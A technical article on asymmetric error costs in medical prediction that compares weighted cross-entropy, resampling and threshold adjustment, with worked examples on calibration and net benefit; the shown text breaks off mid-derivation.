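# Asymmetric error costs in safety-critical prediction: weighted cross-entropy and utility-based training compared

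## Unequal error costs: the decision rule and the training loss

Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with predictions whose errors do unequal harm. For example, if a program that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia raises a false alarm, a healthy patient gets needless antibiotics or another scan. If it misses a real infection, the patient may die. Standard training methods treat these two mistakes as equally bad, so developers have to account for the difference themselves, either during training or afterwards. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about which works better.

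*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a pneumonia detector, a 121-layer neural network trained on 98,637 images from a public collection of chest X-rays. The network takes an image and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient has pneumonia. A model with this kind of output is called a probabilistic classifier. To turn the probability into a decision, somebody has to choose how high it must be before a doctor acts. This cut-off is the decision threshold.

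During training, a computer compares the network's output for each image with the recorded label and adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output fits the label worse. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded class:

loss = −log p(recorded class)

If an X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" and the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The formula is the same for both classes, so a probability of 0.01 for the correct label adds 4.6 to the total loss whether the patient is ill or healthy, although only the ill patient is in danger.

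### The cost matrix and the decision threshold

A cost matrix records the harm explicitly. It is a table with a row for each possible prediction, a column for each true class, and a cost in every cell. Suppose that a missed pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio that Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, use as their leading example. If correct decisions cost nothing, the matrix is:

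| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | c_FP = 1 |
| Do not treat | c_FN = 99 | 0 |

Here c_FP is the cost of a false positive (a false alarm) and c_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed case). Costs need not be measured in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness, and requires only that a wrong prediction cost more than the right one for the same true class. If this condition fails for one of the two classes, the best policy is to give every patient the same prediction.

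A utility function expresses the same information as a cost matrix, but as benefits to maximise. Autor and colleagues write it as u(a, y), the benefit of taking action a when the true class is y. Multiplying every entry of a cost matrix by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, does not change the best decisions. Minimising expected cost therefore leads to the same decisions as maximising the matching utility.

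The rule of least expected cost is to work out the average cost of each available action, given the probabilities, and take the cheapest. Let p be the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Leaving the patient untreated is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Treatment is at least as good when

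(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and solving for p gives

p ≥ t, where t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan derived the threshold for any reasonable two-class cost matrix. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling, 2006) gives it in this short form. The idea appeared much earlier in medicine. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces the first formal analyses to Pauker and Kassirer in 1975.

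With equal costs, the threshold t is 0.5. If a missed case costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, t = 1 / (1 + 19) = 0.05, and at 99 to 1 it is 0.01. For a patient with a 3% chance of pneumonia, treatment has an expected cost of 0.97. At 19 to 1, the expected cost of no treatment is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57, so the doctor should not treat. At 99 to 1, it rises to 2.97, so the doctor should treat.

The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t. An American guideline that Dominitz and Manski cite recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 0.0166. Under the simple matrix, this threshold treats a missed cancer as about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. For syphilis, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) puts the cost of a missed detection at 10 to 100 times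 that of unnecessary treatment, which corresponds to thresholds from about 0.09 down to 0.01.

Correct decisions usually have a cost too. A patient with pneumonia who gets antibiotics still bears the side effects. Elkan's general formula accounts for this by defining c_FP as the extra cost of treating a healthy patient rather than not treating them, and c_FN as the extra cost of leaving an ill patient untreated rather than treating them. If antibiotics cost 1 for anybody who takes them and untreated pneumonia costs 20, then c_FP is 1, c_FN is 19, and the threshold is again 0.05.

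Such a table is easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a public dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost matrix charged 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But refusing a customer brings the bank no cash flow, whether or not that customer would have repaid. The 1 is a lost profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5, which is lost principal. The mistake doesn't change the decisions, because under both the faulty matrix and a corrected one the bank should refuse when the probability of default exceeds one in six. It does change the totals. A bank with one customer of each of the four types loses 4, and a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay gains 4. The difference is 8, but the faulty matrix gives 6. Elkan therefore recommends accounting in benefits, measured from the bank's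 position before the decision.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole sum by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% of the sum by approving a legitimate one. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 0.15, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 0.04. With more than two classes, no single cut-off exists, but choosing the action with the lowest expected cost still works.

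### Calibration and strictly proper losses

The threshold rule treats p as the patient's true risk, but a model supplies only an estimate. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, makes the estimate safe to use in this way. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) define a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs, the positive class occurs in a fraction v of the cases with that output. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, 5 in 100 should turn out to be ill.

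Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day costs 0.1 and going without one in the rain costs 0.9, so someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella when it was 10% or more. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same threshold, however crude the forecast. The proof groups the days by forecast. On days with a forecast of v, it rains with frequency v, so carrying the umbrella costs (1 − v) × 0.1 on average and leaving it at home costs v × 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain was v would compare the same two costs, so the threshold is the same. Conversely, if taking the predictions at face value is the best policy for every possible set of payoffs, the predictor must be calibrated.

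A model can rank patients well and still lead to bad decisions. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate-cancer model by ten. This changes neither the order of the patients nor the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen healthy one. But a man with a 40% risk is now told it is 4%, which is below the 10% threshold for a biopsy, so he doesn't get a biopsy he should have had.

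Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between patients. Gopalan and Hu also point out that calibration across a whole population can hide serious errors in a small group, such as patients with a particular medical history.

Cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibrated outputs because it is a strictly proper loss: its expected value has a single minimum, at the true probability. If the true risk is q and the model outputs p, the expected cross-entropy is

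−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Squared error has the same property. Absolute error lacks it. Its expected value, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, is a straight line in p, and unless q is exactly 0.5 the lowest point is at 0 or 1. A model trained on absolute error does best by sounding certain.

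Strict propriety concerns the best possible output, which a real network may not reach. There may be too little data, or the model may be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. Dominitz and Manski show that the right threshold for the true probabilities can then be wrong for the estimated ones, and they study how to choose the model and the threshold together.

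A single threshold t doesn't require full calibration. The observed frequency only has to lie on the same side of t as the prediction. Naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly, so Elkan recommended finding their working threshold from data. Sheng and Ling tested the same remedy on decision trees. In nine of twelve datasets, a threshold chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the training data to check on) gave clearly lower error costs than the theoretical one. The formula probably did poorly because decision trees of that period gave rough probability estimates. The result is a reason to check calibration before using t, not evidence against the formula.

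### Unequal costs and class imbalance

Engineers often also use class weights to address a different problem, class imbalance. In most medical datasets the disease is rare, so a model can reach a high accuracy by calling everybody healthy. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained their pneumonia detector with weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its recorded class. The weight for pneumonia images was the share of images without pneumonia, and the weight for the others was the share with it. If 1% of the images show pneumonia, the ratio of the weights is 99 to 1. This matches the cost ratio from the matrix above, but it comes from counting images rather than judging harm. Autor and colleagues note that either class imbalance or unequal error costs could lead an engineer to such weights.

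Weights based on class frequency can change even when the harm from a missed case does not. Suppose a hospital moves its pneumonia detector from a screening clinic, where 1% of patients have pneumonia, to a ward where 30% do. The weight ratio falls from 99:1 to about 2.3:1, although a missed pneumonia is no less dangerous on the ward.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, argue that imbalance is not a problem in itself. A rule that puts every patient at low risk is right 99% of the time when 1% have the disease, but this is a defect of accuracy as a yardstick, and of 0.5 as a threshold. They fitted models to data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of them malignant. With a threshold of 0.5, ordinary logistic regression found only 31% of the cancers in the test set, while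 it correctly cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, brought both figures to around 70 to 80%. Balancing the training data artificially, by discarding benign cases or by duplicating or synthesising malignant ones, gave much the same figures at a threshold of 0.5. It did not improve the AUC, which stayed at 0.79 to 0.80, and it left the predicted risks far too high.

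However, the threshold of 0.192 is also a frequency. It implies that a missed cancer is about 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and a gynaecologist might well want a higher ratio.

Current work still mixes correction for class imbalance with adjustment for unequal error costs. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) lists class weighting, cost-sensitive weighting and threshold adjustment among the common corrections for imbalance. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* describes a program that predicts whether a blood sample will grow bacteria. The program uses balanced class weights in training because positive cultures are rare, and a default threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 because clinicians worry about missing a positive culture. With calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.3 would imply a cost ratio of 2.3 to 1 between missed positives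 and false alarms. The ratio is different here because the class weights have already raised the predicted probabilities. The developers do advise users to choose the threshold from local validation data.

### Net benefit

To compare models when errors have unequal costs, medical researchers often use net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives weighted by the threshold odds, divided by the number of patients:

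net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

The formula follows from the cost matrix. Compared with treating nobody, using the model reduces the total cost by c_FN for each ill patient it flags and increases it by c_FP for each healthy patient it flags. Dividing the net reduction by c_FN expresses it in units of missed cases, and c_FP / c_FN equals t / (1 − t).

For example, a model screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and flags 80 of the ill patients and 300 of the healthy ones. At a threshold of 0.1, a missed case counts as much as 9 false alarms, so the 300 false positives cancel 300 / 9 = 33.3 true positives. That leaves 46.7 true positives, for a net benefit of 46.7 / 1,000, or about 0.047. Treating everybody gives 100 true positives and 900 false positives, for a net benefit of (100 − 900 / 9) / 1,000 = 0. Treating nobody also has a net benefit of 0, by definition. The model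 is therefore worth as much as a test that finds 4.7 ill patients per 100 tested and raises no false alarms.

The answer depends heavily on the costs. Suppose the 80 and the 300 came from a yes-or-no test whose results stay fixed, and the hospital decides that a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The test now scores 0.077 and treating everybody scores 0.091, so the hospital would do better to treat everybody without testing.

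Net benefit also quantifies the effect of poor calibration. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) simulated a disease with 20% prevalence and a model with an AUC of 0.75, then shifted the predictions up or down without changing their ranking.

| Strategy | t = 0.05 | t = 0.10 | t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 0.1579 | 0.1111 | 0.0000 |
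| Well-calibrated model | 0.1595 | 0.1236 | 0.0716 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.1583 | 0.1160 | 0.0423 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.1483 | 0.0986 | 0.0413 |
| Model that severely underestimates risk | 0.0921 | 0.0372 | 0.0076 |

All four models have the same AUC. At thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, the two that underestimate risk do worse than treating everybody. Even the well-calibrated model does only slightly better than treating everybody at 0.05, because at a cost ratio of 19 to 1 nearly everybody is worth treating.

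The same simulation shows why a good training loss can be a poor measure of clinical value. Assel and colleagues used the Brier score, a strictly proper score equal to the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, to compare two tests. The first detects 95% of ill patients and clears 50% of healthy ones, while the second detects 50% and clears 95%. The second test has the better Brier score because most patients are healthy, but the first has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 0.05 (0.169 versus 0.098).

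### Where costs can enter

An engineer can include the cost matrix in a system in three ways. The first is to weight the classes, for example by multiplying the cross-entropy of every pneumonia image by 99. This takes one line of code, but it allows only one weight per true class, so with several diseases it cannot express that one wrong diagnosis is worse than another for the same patient. The second is to train with a utility-based objective, which puts the utility function or cost matrix itself into the loss. The simplest kind, an expected-cost loss, equals (1 − p) × c_FN when the patient is ill and p × c_FP when the patient is healthy. The third is to adjust the decision after training. The model learns from plain cross-entropy, and the costs affect only the threshold t, so a hospital that revises the costs can change t without retraining.

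In 2001, Elkan recommended post-training adjustment for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods then in use. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, from 2010, favored weighting. It shows that, given enough data, applying a threshold after ordinary training is optimal if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it cannot, the best model to train depends on the cost ratio.

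## How class weights change predicted probabilities

With a weight w for each class, the weighted cross-entropy of one training example is:

loss = −w(recorded class) × log p(recorded class)

Suppose an engineer gives pneumonia images a weight of 9 and healthy images a weight of 1. An output of 0.5 on a pneumonia image then adds 9 × 0.69 = 6.2 to the total loss, while the same output on a healthy image adds 0.69. Training therefore pushes the output up for every image that might show pneumonia, and the output no longer estimates the risk of pneumonia. The size of the change can be calculated briefly for a model of unlimited capacity, which can represent any relation between inputs and outputs.

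### The optimum of weighted cross-entropy

Take a group of patients with identical inputs, and let q_k be the true share of the group that belongs to class k. A model of unlimited capacity can choose its output for this group without affecting its output for anybody else. The best choice minimises the expected loss

−Σ w_k q_k log p_k

Let S be the sum of all the products w_k q_k, and let r_k = w_k q_k / S. The r_k add up to 1, so they form a set of probabilities, and the expected loss equals

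S × (−Σ r_k log p_k)

S does not depend on the output. The part in brackets is the ordinary expected cross-entropy for a population in which class k has frequency r_k. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, its only minimum is at p_k = r_k, which gives

p_k = w_k q_k / Σ_j w_j q_j

With two classes, a weight of w on the positives and a weight of 1 on the negatives, this becomes

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

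The formula is simpler in odds. The predicted odds p / (1 − p) equal w times the true odds q / (1 − q), so the weight multiplies the odds in every case by the same number. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents, proves the two-class result by differentiation and states it in logarithms, where weighting adds log w to the log-odds of every prediction.

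A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. Weighting positives by 9 makes the odds even, so the model outputs 0.50. A hospital that uses this weight and treats every patient with an output of 0.5 or above will treat the same patients as a hospital with an unweighted model and a threshold of 0.1. For any weight w, the weighted output reaches 0.5 exactly when q reaches 1 / (1 + w). If w is the cost ratio c_FN / c_FP, this is the threshold t from the cost matrix.

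| True risk | Output with weight 9 | Output with weight 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Autor and colleagues point out that at a ratio of 99 to 1, a high output is optimal for all but very low risks. A doctor who read the last column as risks would think that a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia almost certainly had it.

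The weights do not change how the patients are ranked, since p rises whenever q rises, so in theory they do not change the AUC. *Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance* (2026) reports a test with a weight of about 185 on each patient whose disease progressed. An XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it) had an AUC of 0.901 with the weights and 0.912 without them.

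### Recovering the true probabilities

Anybody who knows the weight can solve the two-class formula for q:

q = p / (p + w(1 − p))

With more than two classes, the equivalent is to divide each predicted probability by its class weight and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this correction on the chest X-ray task from CheXNet. They trained networks of the same design on the full public collection of 112,120 images, weighting pneumonia 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as no pneumonia. The highest ratio is close to the one in the original CheXNet work, because fewer than 2% of the images are labeled as pneumonia. For each ratio, they trained 400 networks on different splits of the data and scored each image by averaging the predictions of the 80 networks not trained on it.

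Caplin and colleagues then sorted the images into ten groups by output and compared the average output in each group with the share of images labeled as pneumonia. Before correction, the two agreed only when the weights were equal. At ratios of 9 and 99 the outputs were far too high, but they lay close to the curve that the formula predicts. After the correction, the outputs from all three sets of networks agreed well with the observed frequencies. They judged the agreement from plots and did not report a numerical measure of error.

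Caplin and colleagues' argument for the correction requires only that the network be what they call loss-calibrated, meaning that the loss can't be reduced by taking all the images with one output value and giving them a different value. This is a weaker requirement than unlimited capacity. Suppose that a fraction f of the images with output a show pneumonia. The output with the lowest weighted loss for this group is wf / (wf + 1 − f). If the network is loss-calibrated, a must equal this number, and the inverse formula turns a back into f. The correction therefore works for a loss-calibrated network even if it is bad at telling patients apart. The same correction works for any differentiable strictly proper loss, including squared error.

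Real networks may not be loss-calibrated. Single deep networks are often overconfident, and Caplin and colleagues think their corrected outputs were so well calibrated probably because they averaged 80 networks. A hospital with one weighted network should check the corrected probabilities on held-out patients before relying on them.

### Counting the costs twice

Suppose a hospital decides that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer weights the positives by 9. Later a colleague, working from the same cost matrix, sets the decision threshold to 0.1. Either step would have been enough. Together they count the cost ratio twice, because a weighted output of 0.1 corresponds to a true risk of

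0.1 / (0.1 + 9 × 0.9) = 0.012

The hospital now treats everyone with a risk above about 1.2%, as if a missed case were 81 (9 squared) times as bad as a false alarm. A patient with a 5% risk gets a weighted output of 0.32 and is treated. At the hospital's own cost ratio, treating this patient has an expected cost of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for not treating.

By default, the program in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* combines balanced class weights with a threshold of 0.3 and does not recalibrate. The paper gives the usual share of positive cultures as 5 to 15%. At 10%, balanced weights have a ratio of 9 to 1, so a weighted output of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of about 4.5%. This implies a cost ratio of 21 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for an unweighted model at the same threshold. The implied ratio would be 44 to 1 at a hospital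 where 5% of cultures are positive, and 13 to 1 where 15% are.

These figures assume that the models reach the weighted optimum, which the program's very shallow trees may not do. The default of 0.3 may still be reasonable, since the developers chose it from the results of their earlier work and not from a cost matrix. But a hospital can't tell from the threshold what trade-off it has accepted. The program also lets users switch the weights off and adjust only the threshold.

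### What class weights cannot express

In a two-class problem, one ratio of weights is enough to set the relative penalties for the two possible mistakes. With more than two classes, the weights cannot set a separate penalty for each mistake, because K classes allow K(K − 1) possible mistakes but have only K weights. For example, a model that chooses among ten diagnoses can make 90 different mistakes but has only 10 class weights.

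Class weights are still enough if all mistakes on a given true class have the same cost. If c_k is the cost of any wrong answer when the true class is k, the expected cost of predicting class i is the sum of c_k q_k over all the other classes. The prediction with the lowest expected cost is therefore the class with the largest c_k q_k. This is the class with the highest output if the weights equal the costs.

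In medicine, the cost often depends on the wrong answer as well. For example, suppose a program sorts chest X-rays into healthy, pneumonia and tumour. A patient whose tumour the program mistakes for pneumonia will probably come back for a second X-ray, and a doctor may find the tumour then. A patient whom the program calls healthy goes home. The costs might be:

| | Healthy | Pneumonia | Tumour |
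|---|---|---|---|
| Predict healthy | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Predict pneumonia | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Predict tumour | 5 | 5 | 0 |

One patient has a 95% chance of being healthy, a 5% chance of pneumonia and no chance of a tumour. Predicting "healthy" has an expected cost of 0.5 and predicting "pneumonia" 0.95, so "healthy" is the better answer. Another patient has chances of 93.1%, 4.9% and 2%, respectively. The expected costs are now 2.49 for "healthy", 1.33 for "pneumonia" and 4.9 for "tumour", so the program should predict pneumonia, mainly because of the possible tumour.

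No set of class weights gives both answers. For both patients, "healthy" is 19 times as likely as "pneumonia". Weights multiply this ratio by the same constant for both patients, so if the weighted output is higher for "healthy" than for "pneumonia" in the first patient, it is also higher in the second. A model with calibrated probabilities avoids this problem, because the hospital can work out the expected cost of each answer from the full cost matrix. Losses that use every entry of the matrix also avoid it.

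Caplin and colleagues extend their formula to a loss with a separate weight for every pair of true class and output. This loss treats each class as its own yes-or-no question. At the optimum, the outputs are distorted in a way that depends on all the classes, and they need not add up to 1.

### Resampling as a form of weighting

Much of the evidence on corrections for class imbalance comes from resampling, which changes the training data instead of the loss. Random oversampling duplicates cases from the rare class. If every positive case appears nine times, its loss is counted nine times, as if it had a weight of 9. Random undersampling discards cases from the common class, which gives the same balance on average but leaves less training data. SMOTE creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between real ones, so it changes their distribution as well as their number.

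Elkan proved in 2001 that multiplying the number of negative examples, or their weight, by t / (1 − t) makes a learning method that uses a threshold of 0.5 decide at a threshold t instead. For t = 0.1 the factor is 1/9, which gives the same ratio as a weight of 9 on the positives.

Class weighting can inflate predicted probabilities as much as resampling does, though some engineers treat only resampling as harmful. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a hospital warning system for data in which 4.4% of the time windows contain an event. Its developers rejected oversampling because it would overstate the risk, but they weighted the events by about 22. At the weighted optimum, a patient with a true risk of 4.4% gets an output of about 0.5, the same as if the events had been oversampled until both classes were equal in size.

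van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the distortion in their ovarian cancer data. They tested only resampling and left weighting to later work, but the formula for weights predicts their results closely. They fitted logistic regressions to 2,695 women, 518 of them with cancer, using the patient's age, the diameter of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. They then tested the models on another 674 women.

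The main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount you would have to add to the log-odds of every prediction to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. The intercept was 0.06 without any correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 after resampling. Balancing the two groups is equivalent to weighting the cancers by 2,177 / 518 = 4.2. According to the formula, this should add log 4.2 = 1.44 to the log-odds, which would give an intercept of −1.44.

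They also ran simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of predictors and frequency of the disease, with 2,000 runs for each. The intercepts again match the theory:

| Share of patients with the disease | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercepts after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

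Resampling did not make up for this with better ranking. No resampled model had a higher median AUC than the uncorrected one in any scenario, and undersampling often lowered it, especially when the disease was rare. At a prevalence of 1% and a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models typically found none of the ill patients. Lowering the threshold to the prevalence balanced sensitivity (the share of ill patients found) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) about as well as resampling did.

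In the ovarian data, the resampled models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so a hospital using them at those thresholds would have done better to refer nobody for specialist surgery. An output of 0.3 from a balanced model corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so a doctor who meant to refer only women with a risk above 30% would have referred many more than intended.

A distortion that is a constant shift in log-odds is easy to remove. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted the intercept on the original training data, which brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in a set of models with 24 predictors for which undersampling had left about 25 ill and 25 healthy patients. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derives a correction for resampled models and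 tests it in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The correction generally improved calibration and left the AUC unchanged. Resampling can also make predictions too extreme, which a constant shift does not fix. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues saw this problem most clearly with SMOTE.

Direct measurements on weighted clinical models show the same overestimation. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026), two class-weighted models had calibration intercepts of −0.98 and −1.28. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from the model's outputs to the observed frequencies, changed the main model's intercept from −0.98 to 0.40 and lowered its Brier score from 0.057 to 0.049. The recalibrated model still had clear calibration errors among the children with the highest predicted risks.

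### Why tree ensembles respond differently

Balancing changes the predicted probabilities of logistic regression almost exactly as the formula predicts. Its effect on models built from many decision trees is harder to predict. *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) repeated the simulations with six kinds of model and found that resampling generally led to overestimated risks. The one exception at a prevalence of 20% was oversampling with random forests, which average many separately grown trees. These models stayed well calibrated. But on real data from intensive-care patients, the random forest with oversampling also overestimated the risk of death. Carriero and colleagues could not explain the difference.

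Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, compared class weights and resampling directly. The study used random forests and gradient boosting (the family of methods that includes XGBoost) on five public datasets, in which the common class was between 1.9 and 70 times as large as the rare one. Liu measured the expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into ten bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency. The averages over all datasets and models were:

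| Training method | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |

Liu concludes that altering the data, rather than rebalancing the loss, causes the harm, and recommends class weights to people who need calibrated probabilities. The figures support this only weakly, because class weights did much better than undersampling but only 0.006 better than oversampling.

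The results for the most imbalanced dataset suggest a different explanation. It has 34 positive cases among 2,417, so balanced weights count each positive case about 70 times as much as each negative one. A model that minimized the weighted loss would give an output of 0.5 for a case with the average risk of 1.4%, and its calibration error would be very large unless it could separate the classes almost perfectly. The measured error was 0.009, compared with 0.008 without weights, so the weights had hardly changed the predictions.

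The probable reason is that Liu let the trees grow without a depth limit. Each tree in the random forest then splits the training data until every leaf, the end of a branch, contains cases from only one class. A leaf with only negative cases outputs 0 and a leaf with only positive cases outputs 1, whatever the weights are. Duplicating a positive case changes little, because the copies end up in the same leaf. Weights can still affect where a tree splits. Elkan showed that class proportions influence standard splitting rules such as the Gini index, but argued that the effect is usually small because these rules closely resemble one that they don't affect. Undersampling is different because it removes most of the negative cases, which leaves fewer negative leaves and makes a new case more likely to land in a positive one. This explanation fits the random forests better than the boosted trees,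 whose leaves had to contain at least 20 cases.

Another explanation for the very large error (0.395) after undersampling on this dataset, according to Liu, is that only about 50 training cases remained. Liu's evidence is that a forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had nearly the same error (0.397). But undersampling also produces a balanced random sample, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from the effect of balance. A sample of 50 cases with the original 70-to-1 ratio would have been a better test, although it would have contained at most one or two positive cases.

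The effect of resampling also seems to depend on the type of model. *Tipping the Balance* tested resampling on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, and was poorly calibrated even before any correction, had a Brier score of 0.016 on the original data, 0.017 after oversampling and 0.118 after undersampling. For an XGBoost model of undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, oversampling raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. It also lowered the calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.27, a drop of about 3.1, which is close to the theoretical value of log 24 = 3.2. Oversampling therefore had nearly its full theoretical effect on the XGBoost model and almost none on the random forest.

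Correcting the probabilities afterwards with the inverse formula can overcorrect them, because the formula removes the full theoretical shift even if training produced a smaller one. Liu applied the equivalent correction for resampling to boosted trees trained with SMOTE, and the calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the distribution of the positive cases as well as their number. Another likely factor is that SMOTE had raised the boosted trees' error only from 0.082 to 0.089 in the main experiment, so there was little shift to remove. Isotonic regression, which estimates the correction from held-out data, reduced the error to 0.026.

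## Model capacity: when class weights matter and when they fade

The formula for the weighted optimum describes a model of unlimited capacity. With such a model, a hospital could get the same effect as class weights by moving the threshold. Small models have to give the same output to some patients with different risks, and weights can change which patients those are. Large neural networks, by contrast, can fit every label in the training data, and if training continues for long enough, the weights may stop affecting their decisions.

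### Small models have to err somewhere

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the simple example of a straight line fitted to points from a curve. The line must miss some points, and which ones it misses depends on their weights.

The same thing happens with patients. Suppose that there are three groups of equal size with risks of 2%, 10% and 60%. A missed case costs 19 and a false alarm costs 1, so the decision threshold is 0.05. The best policy is to treat the 10% and 60% groups and leave the 2% group untreated, which costs

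(0.02 × 19 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.40 × 1) / 3 = 0.56 per patient.

Now suppose the model can split the ordered groups only once, like a decision tree with a single branching point. If it isolates the 60% group, the other two groups share an output of 6%, their average risk. This is above the threshold, so the hospital treats everyone, at a cost of (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.76 per patient. No other threshold does better, since treating only the 60% group costs 0.89. The model gives the 2% and 10% groups the same output, so adjustment after training cannot separate them. If the model isolates the 2% group instead, the other two groups share an output of 35% and the hospital follows the best policy, at a cost of 0.56.

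Ordinary cross-entropy is lower for the worse split. A weight of 19 on the ill patients does not correct this, because the weighted loss is also lower for that split. The table gives the average loss per patient with the best possible outputs for each split. The last two rows repeat the calculation with a risk of 30% in the highest group.

| Highest risk | Group that the model isolates | Cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Cost of decisions |
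|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.376 | 1.537 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 2% | 0.464 | 1.730 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.355 | 1.691 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.366 | 1.685 | 0.66 |

When the highest risk is 30%, weighting helps. The weighted loss is now lower for the better split, while the unweighted loss is still lower for the worse one. But the difference is tiny, and at 31% the weighted loss is again lower for the worse split. An expected-cost loss gives the better split in every case. Like absolute error, it is lowest for any group at an output of 0 or 1, where it equals the cost of not treating the group (0) or treating it (1).

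### Cross-entropy as a sum over all cost ratios

Cross-entropy goes wrong here because it rewards distinctions that don't affect the hospital's decisions. To see this, scale the costs so that a miss costs 1 − t and a false alarm costs t, which makes t the correct threshold. If the model gives an ill patient an output of p, every hospital with a threshold above p misses this patient. Add up the cost of the miss over all these thresholds, with an emphasis of 1 / (t(1 − t)) on each:

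∫ (1 − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt = ∫ (1 / t) dt = −log p, with t running from p to 1.

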